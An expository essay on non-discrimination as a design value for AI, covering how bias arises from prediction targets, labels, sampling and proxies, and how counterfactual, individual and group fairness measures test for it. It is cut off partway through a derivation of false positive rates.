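# Non-discrimination as a design value for AI: finding and correcting bias by race, gender and social status

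## Non-discrimination among the values of AI design, and how AI systems come to discriminate

Non-discrimination, as a design value for artificial intelligence, requires that a system not wrongfully disadvantage people because of their race, sex, age or, on some lists, class and wealth. The issue is urgent because companies and public bodies use software to help decide whom to hire, lend to, insure, treat and police. Most of this software relies on machine learning, in which a program works out a rule from many past cases (the training data) and applies it to new ones. Such a rule can leave one group worse off even though nobody wrote it to do so.

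People who agree that AI systems should not discriminate still disagree about what that requires. Some hold that a decision must not depend on a person's race, gender or social status. Others judge a system by its results for each group. Some want the people affected to help decide what counts as discrimination, and others think that correcting a system leaves the real injustice unchanged. Two prior questions underlie this disagreement: where the value of non-discrimination comes from, and how a system comes to violate it.

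### From dignity down to non-discrimination

In *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020) take their values from the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union. They arrange these in a values hierarchy, which translates abstract values into norms (properties a technology should have) and norms into design requirements specific enough to implement. In their example, people in a given setting may take privacy to mean informed consent, confidentiality and a right to have their data erased. Designers then implement informed consent as an opt-in box that is unchecked by default, and confidentiality as a form of encryption.

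The Charter's official explanations call human dignity "the real basis of fundamental rights". Dignity is hard to define directly, so Aizenberg and van den Hoven follow the philosopher Moshe Halbertal and look at the ways people violate it. People can humiliate someone, which includes taking away their control over how others represent them. They can also use someone as an exchangeable means to an end, or treat what that person has to offer as superfluous. Discrimination by software counts as humiliation on this account, because it leaves someone helpless before an opaque and biased decision.

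The next level down holds four values that serve dignity. Freedom here is mostly autonomy, including the freedom not to have a machine judge you by what your data suggest you might do. The Charter's ban on discrimination falls under equality. Solidarity is society's duty to members who fall ill, lose their work or lack the means to live decently. The right to life belongs to the Charter's chapter on dignity, but the two authors move it down a level because it bears so directly on safety.

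The third level contains non-discrimination, privacy, transparency and safety, the values most familiar from discussions of AI ethics. This list is open to additions. A value on this level can support more than one value above it. For example, privacy supports both freedom and equality, and transparency supports both freedom and solidarity.

Each lower item on the map exists *for the sake of* a higher one. The map uses the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's account, which distinguishes four forms of this relation. Suppose a firm screens job applications by software. Checking the rejections of men and women every month is a *means* to non-discrimination. Making the software equally accurate for both sexes is a *goal that contributes* to it. Keeping a record of applicants' sex *enables* the monthly check, though the record alone does not make the screening fairer. Scrapping a pointless height requirement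 *removes an obstacle* to non-discrimination.

Nobody can derive "check the rejections every month" from "do not discriminate" as one derives a theorem from axioms, because a norm that captures the value in one setting may be insufficient or irrelevant in another. Two people can agree on the value but not on the proposed norm, and the map shows exactly where they disagree. Its lower levels are left for the people affected to fill in.

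Non-discrimination sits below dignity in the derivation because it is more specific, so "third-order" does not mean less important. A system that discriminates fails equality, and therefore dignity, however well it does on everything else. Aizenberg and van den Hoven therefore argue that when no available design meets the requirements, designers should trace those requirements back to the right that would suffer, and accept that AI would do harm there and should not be used, much as a car that fails certification is kept off the road.

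They admit that their starting point is a choice, and other societies may start elsewhere. They also read the Charter as a statement of moral values rather than as case law, so a design that follows their method may have to do more than the law requires.

### The protected grounds and the basic terms

Article 21 of the Charter bans discrimination on "any ground such as" a person's age, sex, sexual orientation or disability. It also names race, colour, language, genetic features, ethnic and social origin, and membership of a national minority, as well as religion or belief, political and other opinions, birth and property. The words "such as" mean that the list is not complete.

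Social origin, property and birth cover much of what people mean by social status, such as class, income and caste. Many laws cover less. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, a central statute on discrimination at work, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. An employer's bias against working-class accents does not by itself violate it.

A *protected characteristic* is a trait, such as religion, on which the law forbids discrimination. A café owner may turn a customer away for bringing a dog, but not for being Muslim. *Bias* is a systematic difference in how a system treats groups of people or in how it errs about them. A telephone service is biased if it mishears callers with a Scottish accent twice as often as other callers. *Discrimination* is a narrower term. It means wrongful disadvantage connected with a protected characteristic, as law or ethics defines it.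 A bank discriminates if it demands extra guarantees from customers of one ethnic group when nothing in their finances warrants it.

Lawyers distinguish between direct and indirect discrimination. *Direct discrimination* is worse treatment because of a protected characteristic, as when a landlord refuses a flat to a couple because they are Black. The nearest American term is disparate treatment. *Indirect discrimination*, roughly what American law calls disparate impact, occurs when a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. For example, an office that only hires clerks over 1.80 metres tall applies the same rule to everyone but hires hardly any women. Software can disadvantage women in the same way even if it never receives data on a person's sex.

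An AI system can be biased without discriminating. *Bias and Discrimination in AI* (2021), a review across computer science, law and social research, points out that technical papers often treat "bias" and "discrimination" as synonyms. It gives the example of hiring software that favours the young. Whether this is discrimination depends on whether the job justifies hiring more young people than old ones, which the ratio of young to old recruits cannot show. A theatre casting schoolchildren, for example, has a reason to favour young applicants that an accountancy firm lacks.

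Unequal treatment is harder to challenge when it rests on an accurate measurement, because the accuracy looks like a defence. In *Beyond bias and discrimination*, Giovanola and Tiribelli (2022) imagine an American health insurer whose software correctly identifies every smoker. Smoking is especially common among people in harsh economic conditions, who already have poor access to care. If the software raises their premiums or moves them down the waiting list for subsidised treatment, it burdens the poor even though its data contain no errors. Whether this is discrimination depends on whether poverty is a protected ground and whether the insurer has a good enough reason. Giovanola and Tiribelli conclude that fairness requires more than removing bias. In their view, discrimination is wrong because it disrespects a person's standing as an equal, which is a matter of dignity.

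### What to predict

Bias can enter at almost every step of building and running a system, and the earliest is the choice of what to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the standard illustration. American health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex illnesses for programmes that give them extra nursing and appointments. The researchers obtained the scores that one widely used product gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th. The researchers compared each score with the patient's subsequent illness and medical costs.

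At the 97th percentile of the software's scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Yet at any given score the two groups cost about the same. The software's makers had trained it to predict costs without using race, and it predicted them well. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of illnesses, probably because of obstacles to getting care and strained relations with doctors. An accurate forecast of spending therefore understated how ill Black patients were.

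The researchers simulated a fair selection by swapping healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it, until the marginal patients of both groups were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The much-quoted 46.5% needs some caution because the simulation used illnesses that a hospital would have to forecast. The team also trained new predictors on the same data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Changing the target therefore nearly doubled the Black share, but the increase was much smaller than in the simulation.

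Later work has mostly supported the diagnosis. The maker repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing cost with an index of cost and health reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, judged that designers can prevent and repair such errors "at least in some circumstances" by choosing the target well. Other tools have the same weakness. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* examined four that predict whether a patient will return to hospital, and all four forecast the use of care, which depends on insurance and access as well as need.

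### Labels

A designer may pick the right target and still train the model on wrong labels, the recorded answers for past cases. In medicine, the label is often a doctor's diagnosis, which only people who see a doctor can have. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) shows that a diabetes model trained on doctors' diagnoses underestimated the risk in every group, and most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though its inputs included each patient's race or ethnicity.

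The effect of training models on recorded diagnoses is easier to measure where researchers have tested everybody. UK Biobank, a large British health study, took blood from its participants at enrolment whether or not a doctor saw a need. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) used the results for 186,449 people. Of those whose blood values fell in the range for diabetes, 19% had no record of the condition; for anaemia the figure was 62%. The team then trained models to identify people without a diagnosis who should be tested. Models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer of the people with abnormal values than models trained on the blood tests.

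Missing diagnoses of anaemia were more common among white and less deprived participants. Within five years, the share of anaemic participants whose diagnosis appeared in doctors' records was 14 percentage points higher among non-white participants than white ones, and 11 points higher in the most deprived fifth than in the least deprived. Severity did not explain the difference. Faulty labels are therefore not always biased against the disadvantaged group, and someone has to check the direction of the bias.

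### Sampling

Sampling determines which people appear in the training data. The best-known illustration is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' systems for classifying a person's gender from a photograph. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Widely used collections of face photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, which suggested that unrepresentative training data caused the gap. The study could not confirm this because the companies had not published their training data. The figures are long out of date. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested newer versions of the same companies' systems for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that errors had fallen, most of all for darker-skinned women.

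More recent experiments suggest that sampling matters less than people assumed. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data of seven well-known datasets, five of tables and two of medical images, and left the test data intact. They measured the gap in true positive rates, meaning how much more often the model gives the favourable answer to the advantaged group, among people who should get it. In American census data, used to predict who earns over $50,000, the gap between men and women was 0.08. It rose to 0.09 with 80% of the women removed, and reached 0.21 only when all of them were removed. In most of the datasets the gap hardly changed.

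Corrupting the labels widened the gap far more than removing women from the training data. When the team relabeled one in five of the high-earning women as low earners, the gap rose to 0.21, the same as when it removed all women. When it relabeled all the high-earning women, the gap reached 0.55.

These results do not refute the sampling explanation of *Gender Shades*. Ceccon and colleagues did not test face analysis, and a rule about income learned from men may carry over to women more easily than a rule about faces carries over from light skin to dark. In their two image datasets, removing women from the chest images widened the gap significantly, but removing dark skin from the skin images did not. The experiments do undermine the habit of treating more data from the neglected group as a cure, since more data may not help if that group's labels are wrong.

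### Input features and proxies

The features are the facts about a person that the system receives. Some are *proxies*, permitted data, such as a postcode, that carry information about a protected characteristic. Deleting race from the inputs therefore does not delete its influence. Ceccon and colleagues measured how well the remaining data in each dataset predicted the protected trait, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is certainty. The score was 0.93 for gender in the census data and 0.69 for race in a set of criminal records from the American risk tool COMPAS.

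Bad labels widened the gap sharply in the census data but not significantly in the criminal records. This is probably because a model can reproduce the labels' bias for one group alone only when other features reveal who belongs to that group. Otherwise, the bias spreads across everyone and the model gets worse for both groups.

A feature can also do harm by helping a model predict the wrong thing. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) considers software that is meant to predict crime but is trained only on arrests. Two people may have the same arrest record, though only one lives where the police patrol heavily. If neighbourhood has little to do with behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer offences, since it takes fewer to build up the same record there. A model that uses neighbourhood as an input will still give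 that person the higher risk score, because they are more likely to be arrested again.

The preprint *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) gives a condition under which leaving out a doubtful feature makes predictions of the true outcome more accurate. The condition holds if, among people who match on all other features, the doubtful feature tends to rise with the recorded stand-in for the outcome but fall with the true outcome. The proof assumes that the model's prediction changes linearly with the doubtful feature. On the hospital data from 2019, the preprint reports a gain in both accuracy and equity from a cost-predicting model that used only current health, without past spending or demographics. The condition is hard to check because the true outcome usually can't be observed, and in the crime example it had to be simulated.

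Even a seemingly neutral feature like age can introduce racial bias. The US veterans' health service uses a model to predict which patients may die within a year. The model leaves out race, but age influences its predictions the most, and Black veterans die younger on average. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* reports a then-unpublished analysis suggesting that the model may therefore miss Black veterans at high risk.

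### Feedback and use

Once a system is running, its decisions become part of the data used to train the next version. Arrests depend on where the police patrol. If a score based on arrests sends more patrols to a district, the patrols produce more arrests there, which seem to confirm the score when the next version is trained. Giovanola and Tiribelli describe a similar loop in medicine. A doctor follows a mistaken recommendation, the hospital records the treatment, and the model is trained on that record. Because the treatment given always matches the treatment recommended, the data don't show the mistake. This is an argument about how systems can behave, so it carries less weight than the measurements on targets and labels.

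A model that is sound for the people whose data trained it can still produce bias when it is used on others. Coots and colleagues discuss a score for the risk of dying in hospital from heart failure. In its training data, Black patients died less often than White patients, which surprised its makers. One possible explanation is that the Black patients who reached specialist care were those who already had good access to doctors. The same score might underestimate Black patients' risk in a hospital that mainly serves the poor.

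Discrimination can also arise from how people use the scores. Giovanola and Tiribelli note that clinicians may rely on a model without knowing that it is inaccurate for some group, or ignore its alerts for a group because they have so often been wrong. Designers often count on human judgement to catch what the software misses, and the hospital study of 2019 gives rare evidence on whether it does. Doctors there made the final decision on many of the patients, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health at each level of the score would have given 26.9%.

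## The view that a decision must not depend on race, gender or status

The hospital software of 2019 did not use race, yet it ranked Black patients behind White patients who were less ill. Even so, most people would first propose that such systems ignore race, gender and social status. A lender following this rule would make the same decision about an applicant if she were of another race. Americans call the racial version colour-blindness, and the federal government has cited it in opposing disparate-impact law since 2025.

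### Respect for the individual

Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, imagine a head of admissions who discards a college application after a brief look. The applicant's name, Muhammad, suggests a racial group in which crime is more common, and he does not want to risk the college's reputation. Even if the statistic is correct, most people will think that he wrongs Muhammad, and will probably say this is because he did not treat Muhammad as an individual.

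The legal scholar Eidelson (2015), in *Discrimination and Disrespect*, holds that discrimination is wrong in itself when it shows disrespect for someone's standing as a person. A person is autonomous, meaning able to shape their life through their choices. Eidelson's later article, *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, draws two conditions from this. The *character condition* requires anyone judging a person to give reasonable weight to the relevant and available evidence of what that person has made of their life. The *agency condition* requires a prediction about someone's choices to leave room for them to choose otherwise. The head of admissions fails both, because he ignores the record on his desk and treats a crime rate as settling what Muhammad will do. An employer who rejects a man for an old conviction, despite obvious evidence of his rehabilitation, also fails the character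 condition.

There is a strong case against using a trait that has no bearing on the decision. Nobody chooses their race, so a person whom a system marks down for it could not have avoided the penalty. The philosopher Renée Jorgensen makes a similar argument about police forecasts of who will offend. She argues that people are entitled to know in advance which facts will count against them, so that they can avoid them, and that the police should not treat unchosen properties as evidence of law-breaking. She does not object to all statistical prediction. Banning it would rule out machine learning, since every score is an inference from other people's cases.

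But Eidelson rejects colour-blindness. On this account, respect can require decision-makers to consider certain facts, and it never requires them to ignore facts that are true and relevant. If racial bias has distorted the grades and references of Black applicants, an admissions officer who ignores race will misjudge what those applicants have achieved. Shin (2016), in *Treatment as an Individual and the Priority of Persons Over Groups*, similarly finds that the American legal rule of individual treatment does not require ignoring group membership.

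Philosophers also dispute whether autonomy is the right basis. Munch and Knudsen object that a jailer who wrongly locks someone up violates that person's autonomy without overlooking their individuality. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen asks only that a decision-maker use all the relevant information reasonably available, which again allows race to be considered where it is relevant. The argument from respect therefore firmly supports a rule against using race in place of a person's record, but gives much less support to a rule against knowing a person's race.

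For a computer system, "must not depend on race" has two possible meanings, which can conflict. It can ban race as an *input*, so that the system never receives it, or as a *cause*, so that race makes no difference to the decision, even through other data.

### Deleting the trait

The technical name for the ban on inputs is fairness through unawareness. Under this definition, given in *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017), an algorithm is fair as long as it does not explicitly use a protected characteristic. A designer can delete the column that records race or sex and, if the system reads documents, redact names and photographs. A stricter designer also removes proxies, such as postcodes.

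Deleting race from the data is easy to do and to check, but it can fail badly. Suppose that 90% of a city's White residents and 10% of its Black residents live north of the river, and that a lender approves everyone from the north and nobody from the south. If people from both districts apply at the same rate, the lender approves 90% of White applicants and 10% of Black applicants, even though it holds no data on race. If the two groups are equally large, anyone who guesses an applicant's race from the address will be right nine times out of ten. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar case from 2016, in which Amazon's software left some Black neighbourhoods in the United States out of a free-delivery service without explicitly using customers' ethnicity.

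If the lender deleted the address as well, other data would still reveal race, though perhaps less reliably. *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues, 2026) lists employment history and spending patterns among the proxies for race in credit scoring, and universities and hobbies among those for gender in hiring. Redacting the name on a CV doesn't hide the applicant's gender if the CV also mentions a women's rugby club. A lender that deletes everything correlated with race will lose much of the information it needs to predict repayment.

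The problem is worse with social status, because income and schooling are a large part of class, not just clues to it. A lender can't ignore income.

Protected data can also leak from one program into another. Ramadan and colleagues describe a bank whose first program checks new customers for money laundering and lawfully uses their nationality and place of birth to produce a risk score. A second program takes that score as an input when it sets credit limits. Nationality can therefore affect a customer's credit limit, even though it does not appear in the second program's list of inputs.

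Unlike designers who delete sensitive variables, Danesi and colleagues recommend first training a model on all the relevant variables, including sensitive ones, so that people can examine how it treats each group. Their argument is mathematical, and they did not test it on a working system. Still, a firm that deletes its data on race also loses the easiest way to find out whether the deletion worked.

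### Counterfactual fairness

The ban on causes is harder to state. Kusner and colleagues call a decision fair to an individual if it is the same in the actual world and in a world where that individual belonged to a different group. Their formula is:

P(Ŷ(a) = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | x, a)

Here *a* is the person's actual group, *a′* is another group, and *x* is everything else on file. Ŷ(a) is the system's prediction with the group unchanged, and Ŷ(a′) is the prediction it would have made if the person had belonged to the other group and the rest of the file had changed accordingly. The formula requires every possible prediction *y* to be equally likely in both cases.

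To calculate Ŷ(a′), a designer needs a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Kusner and colleagues illustrate it with a car insurer:

race → red car ← aggressive driving → accidents

Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of one race like red cars too, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. The insurer can see what car someone drives but not how aggressively they drive.

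In an invented example, each driver's taste for red equals their aggression, plus 3 if they belong to that race. Ann belongs to it and has an aggression of 4, so her taste for red is 7. Bob does not belong to it, and his aggression and taste for red are both 7. An insurer that has deleted race from its data charges them the same because their taste for red is equal, although Bob is the more dangerous driver. Had Ann been of another race, her taste for red would have been 4 and her premium lower, so the price depends on her race. To remove that dependence in this example, the insurer has to use race as an input. It can then subtract the 3 and charge Ann according to her true aggression, which makes her premium the same whatever her race.

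To do the calculation for Ann, the designer first infers the hidden facts about her (an aggression of 4) from her file, then changes her race in the graph, and finally works out what her file and premium would have been. The safest way to pass the test is to base predictions only on things that race does not influence, though there may be few of these.

Kusner and colleagues tried the method on data from 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year marks from earlier grades and an entrance test. They assumed that race and sex affect all of these scores, so their fair models could not use the scores directly. One fair model instead predicted marks from an estimate of "knowledge", a hidden quantity that influences the scores and is independent of race and sex. Its typical error was 0.929, compared with 0.894 for a model that left out only race and sex and 0.873 for one that used everything.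 When the team changed students' race in a simulation, the predictions of the other two models shifted, though less for the model without race and sex.

The team assumed its causal graph was correct when it ran the simulation, so the simulation could not test the graph. No experiment could fully test it either because, as Kusner and colleagues acknowledge, infinitely many sets of causal equations fit the same data. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) raises the related difficulty that someone must first choose which imaginary worlds to compare with ours and decide what makes one close to ours.

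The standard is also very demanding. If prejudiced employers turn away qualified Black workers, and some of those workers then default on their loans, even a perfect forecast of who will default would fail the standard, because race is one of the causes of default. A lender that meets the standard must in effect bear the cost of the employers' prejudice. Some people will welcome that result, but it requires much more of a lender than ignoring race.

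### Allowing some routes and forbidding others

*Path-specific* fairness relaxes the standard by allowing a trait to affect a decision through some routes in the causal graph but not others. The usual example is graduate admission to Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants got in. The gap vanished within departments. Women had applied more often to departments with few places per applicant. The graph therefore has an arrow from sex to choice of department, another from department to admission, and possibly a third directly from sex to admission. Kusner and colleagues accept the route through departments, reasoning that applicants choose where to apply, but would forbid the direct one. One might still ask why the departments that women preferred had so few places.

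The most detailed recent use of the idea is in hiring, in *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026). The paper uses American population statistics to build 60,884 artificial résumés for five occupations, so that sex, race, age, education, experience, name and home state go together roughly as they do in life. Four language models and four models that read images, all since overtaken by newer ones, scored each résumé from 0 to 100 for a job. The paper then splits the effect of an applicant's race or sex on the score into the part that runs through education and experience, which an employer may be able to defend as job-related, the part that runs through name and home state, which are proxies, and the direct effect, which is whatever remains.

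In 80 of the 120 combinations of model, job, trait and format, the résumé neither stated the applicant's race or sex nor showed a photograph. The team found a direct effect in 49 of those 80. In 6 of the 120, the direct effect and the effect through the rest of the résumé roughly cancelled out, so an auditor comparing average scores would have missed both. Adding a photograph noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

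The 49 cases again show that leaving out the trait is not enough, but the word "direct" should be interpreted carefully. A model that sees only a résumé can learn an applicant's sex only from the résumé. To make the estimates stable, the team merged values of variables with very many values, such as names, so some of the "direct" effect may be the effect of names. With about 12,000 résumés per job, even a small effect can be statistically significant, so the count is a poor guide to the size of the effects. Yu and colleagues also note that they have not yet tried the method on a model with a known, planted bias, and that other people might sort the variables differently. Education, for example, is job-related but also carries the effects of unequal schools.

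### Treating similar people similarly

*Individual fairness* avoids causal graphs. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, require a system to treat people similarly if they are similar for the purpose at hand. Formally:

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

The right-hand side is the distance between two people *x* and *y*, from 0 if they are alike in every way that matters to 1 if they are not alike at all. *Mx* is the system's treatment of *x*, expressed as a set of probabilities, and *D* measures how much the two people's treatments differ. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of approval, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%. The rule prevents sharp cut-offs. If applicants are lined up so that each is 0.1 from the next, the chance of approval takes at least ten steps to go from 0 to 100%.

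Whether a decision follows the rule depends on the measure of distance. If the measure ignores which side of the river people live on, the lender that approves only northerners breaks the rule. If it treats that difference as important, the lender may pass. Dwork and colleagues want a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose the measure, which should be public and open to revision. They concede that obtaining one is among the hardest parts of their approach. The measure may also take disadvantage into account, as some American colleges do when they add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students.

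Software engineers often use a simpler definition, given by Ramadan and colleagues, that any two people whose data differ only in protected characteristics must get the same decision. A system that never receives those characteristics passes automatically, as does the lender by the river, so this definition adds no protection beyond deleting them from the data.

### The matched-pair test

People who hold this view mainly use the matched-pair test to detect decision-makers who break the rule. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) summarises the test's best-known use, a 2004 study by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. They put Black-sounding or white-sounding names on résumés at random, so that the two groups were equally qualified on average, and sent the résumés to employers. Résumés with white-sounding names received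 50% more calls for interview. A better résumé also helped applicants with white-sounding names more.

The logic matches a test that American courts use. In 2020 the Supreme Court described it as changing "one thing at a time" to see whether the outcome changes. In an earlier case, *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (quoted in Phenomenal World, 2019), the court asked whether the employer would have treated a worker of another race the same way if all other facts had been equal.

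Software is easier to test than an employer. An auditor can submit the same file twice with only the name changed, and researchers now do this with language models. But the test detects only the influence of what the auditor changes. The lender by the river would pass if the auditor changed only names, because it bases its decisions only on addresses.

*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) tries to close this gap. Suppose a bank rejects a woman who earns €35,000. An ordinary test compares her treatment with that of men who have similar files. But if discrimination at work has lowered her pay by a tenth, those men are the wrong comparison. The new method first estimates what her file would have looked like had she been a man, with a salary of about €39,000, and then compares her treatment with that of men who have files like that one. It can find discrimination that the ordinary test misses,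 but its accuracy depends on how well it estimates what she would have earned as a man.

### Whether race can change while all else stays the same

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this model of discrimination is wrong. Earlier critics had mostly made the practical point that nobody can change a driver's race at the moment of a traffic stop, but Kohler-Hausmann's objection is conceptual. The word "discriminatory", like "cruel", both describes an act and condemns it. A measured difference in treatment therefore cannot establish discrimination without an account of what racial categories are and a moral theory of what is fair, given what they are.

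Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply the objection to causal graphs. Separate arrows make sense only if someone could, in principle, change one mechanism without changing the others, an assumption called modularity. The Berkeley graph thus treats sex as a bodily fact, like having size 8 feet, that then affects a person's life. But social expectations about what women study are part of what it means to be a woman in that society. If so, an analyst who holds the choice of department fixed has removed part of sex itself, and what remains is not the "effect of sex".

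The same difficulty arises with résumés. Mossé and colleagues give the example of changing an applicant's race from Black to white while keeping the name Jamal and a degree from Howard University, a historically Black university. The name and the degree would no longer mean the same thing to an employer.

Kusner and colleagues defend talk of "changing race" by treating it as shorthand for many smaller changes, each possible on its own even if nobody could make them all together. Other defenders say that the relevant cause is the employer's perception of race, or the signals of race that the employer receives, which an experimenter can change. These replies defend the résumé study but narrow its finding. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) point out that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment, so their studies could establish or discredit claims of discrimination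 in court.

Mossé and colleagues offer a newer reply. They use the example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. The bird pecks at a crimson object both because it is crimson and because it is red, and these explanations describe the same event at different levels of detail. Redness is still a cause even though nobody can change the object from red to blue without also changing its shade. They argue that race is related to names, schools, appearance and social norms as red is related to its shades. An experimenter changes race by changing some of these, and race is a cause if the outcome then changes.

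This answers the objection that race cannot be a cause at all, but an auditor still has to decide which details belong to race and which are separate facts to hold constant. If race includes the university a person attended, a matched pair should differ in university as well as name, and the result may be different. Mossé and colleagues accept that this choice is partly moral, and ask researchers to state it openly so that others can dispute it. Kohler-Hausmann is therefore right that no experiment can settle by itself what counts as discrimination. But the employers in the 2004 study responded to a name that had nothing to do with the work, which is evidence of discrimination on almost any account of race.

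There is less agreement on what to hold constant when testing for bias by social status. An auditor can swap a working-class accent or a poor address for a higher-status one and compare the decisions. But class consists largely of income, schooling and occupation, so an auditor who holds those constant can change little of an applicant's class.

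## The view that a system should be judged by its results for each group

People who judge a system by its results compare those results across groups, as does most technical research on fairness. For example, an auditor can count how often a bank turns away poor applicants who would have repaid, and compare that with the figure for rich applicants. This doesn't require changing an applicant's class while leaving the rest of the file the same, which is impossible. The auditor has to decide who counts as poor, but not which parts of a poor person's life belong to their class.

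### Harm without intent

The hospital software of 2019 ranked many sick Black patients too low, so they missed out on extra nursing. The harm to them would have been the same if its makers had intended it. No patient could have discovered the problem from their own case, because a patient sees one score at most. Researchers found it only by comparing thousands of Black and White patients.

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen has a moral theory that fits this view. According to Hellman's (2014) review of his book *Born Free and Equal?*, he holds that when discrimination is wrong, it is wrong because of the harm it causes, and that harm to people who are already badly off counts for more. He also limits discrimination to *socially salient* groups, those whose membership affects how people treat each other in many areas of life. Race and sex qualify, unlike having freckles. Class presumably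 qualifies too, since it affects schooling, work, housing and marriage.

Rival theories hold that discrimination is wrong because of the decision-maker's mental state. Lippert-Rasmussen objects with cases in which two people do the same thing but hold different beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* recounts one case, in which two researchers perform the same painful experiments on animals. The example assumes that animals matter as much as humans. One researcher knows this, and the other wrongly believes that animals matter less. It is hard to see why the mistaken researcher's experiments would be worse. Theories about motives are also awkward to apply to software, which has no motives.

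The standard objection is that discrimination can be harmless. Suppose a man fires a woman because he dislikes women. She quickly finds a better-paid job, nobody learns of his motive, and women in general are no worse off. Most people will still think he wronged her. Lippert-Rasmussen can reply that the man has a bad character but did nothing impermissible, and others treat the loss of the job as a harm in itself. Whichever reply is right, we could not tell what was wrong with the firing by counting results.

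Something similar can happen in software when two biases cancel out, as Yu and colleagues found with some résumé scores. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, therefore proposes an extra check. An auditor calculates how much each feature contributed to each decision, then trains a second model to guess people's group from those contributions alone. If the second model guesses better than chance, the system is treating the groups differently even if it approves them at the same rate.

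Critics also ask how one person can be to blame for a pattern of disadvantage when each act adds almost nothing to it. This objection is reasonable for a landlord with one flat, but much weaker for a bank that uses a single model to decide millions of applications.

### What to count

Suppose a tax office uses software to choose returns for audit. It deals with 1,000 taxpayers in group A, half of whom have underpaid, and 1,000 in group B, a fifth of whom have. A *confusion matrix* sets the software's predictions against the truth:

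| | Group A: flagged | Group A: not flagged | Group B: flagged | Group B: not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underpaid | 400 | 100 | 160 | 40 |
| Paid in full | 100 | 400 | 40 | 760 |

The *selection rate* is the share of a group that the software flags, which is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. A rule of equal selection rates, also called statistical parity, would forbid this difference. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers the rule suitable for hiring and admissions but hard to defend for predictions of crime. Even flawless software, which would flag every underpayer and nobody else, would break the rule here because the groups underpay at different rates. A practical advantage of the rule is that an auditor can check it without knowing who really underpaid. Every other measure below depends on the recorded outcomes, which may be wrong in the ways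 that labels often are.

An *error rate* is the share of people with the same true status whom the software misclassifies. The false positive rate is the share of honest taxpayers whom it flags, which is 100 of 500 in group A (20%) and 40 of 800 in group B (5%). The false negative rate is the share of underpayers whom it misses, which is 20% in both groups. A system satisfies *equalised odds* if each rate is the same for every group.

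*Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged people who actually underpaid, which is 80% in both groups. The remaining 20% is the false discovery rate. Equal PPV across groups is called predictive parity.

The software is therefore fair to both groups by one measure but not by another. A flagged return is 80% likely to be wrong whichever group the taxpayer belongs to, and this is the figure an inspector wants to know. Honest taxpayers want to know how likely they are to be audited, and that chance is four times as high for those in group A as for those in group B.

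An auditor can also apply any of these measures to part of the population, such as job applicants with the same qualifications. In *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) warn that this can hide a disparity if the characteristic held constant is a proxy. The comparison within departments at Berkeley carries this risk.

The tax office's unequal false positive rates follow from the other figures by arithmetic. Let *p* be a group's base rate and FNR its false negative rate. Out of *n* people, the software correctly flags *np*(1 − FNR). For every person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly. With a PPV of 80%, for example, that is one wrong flag for every four right ones. Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the *n*(1 − *p*) honest people gives the false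 positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

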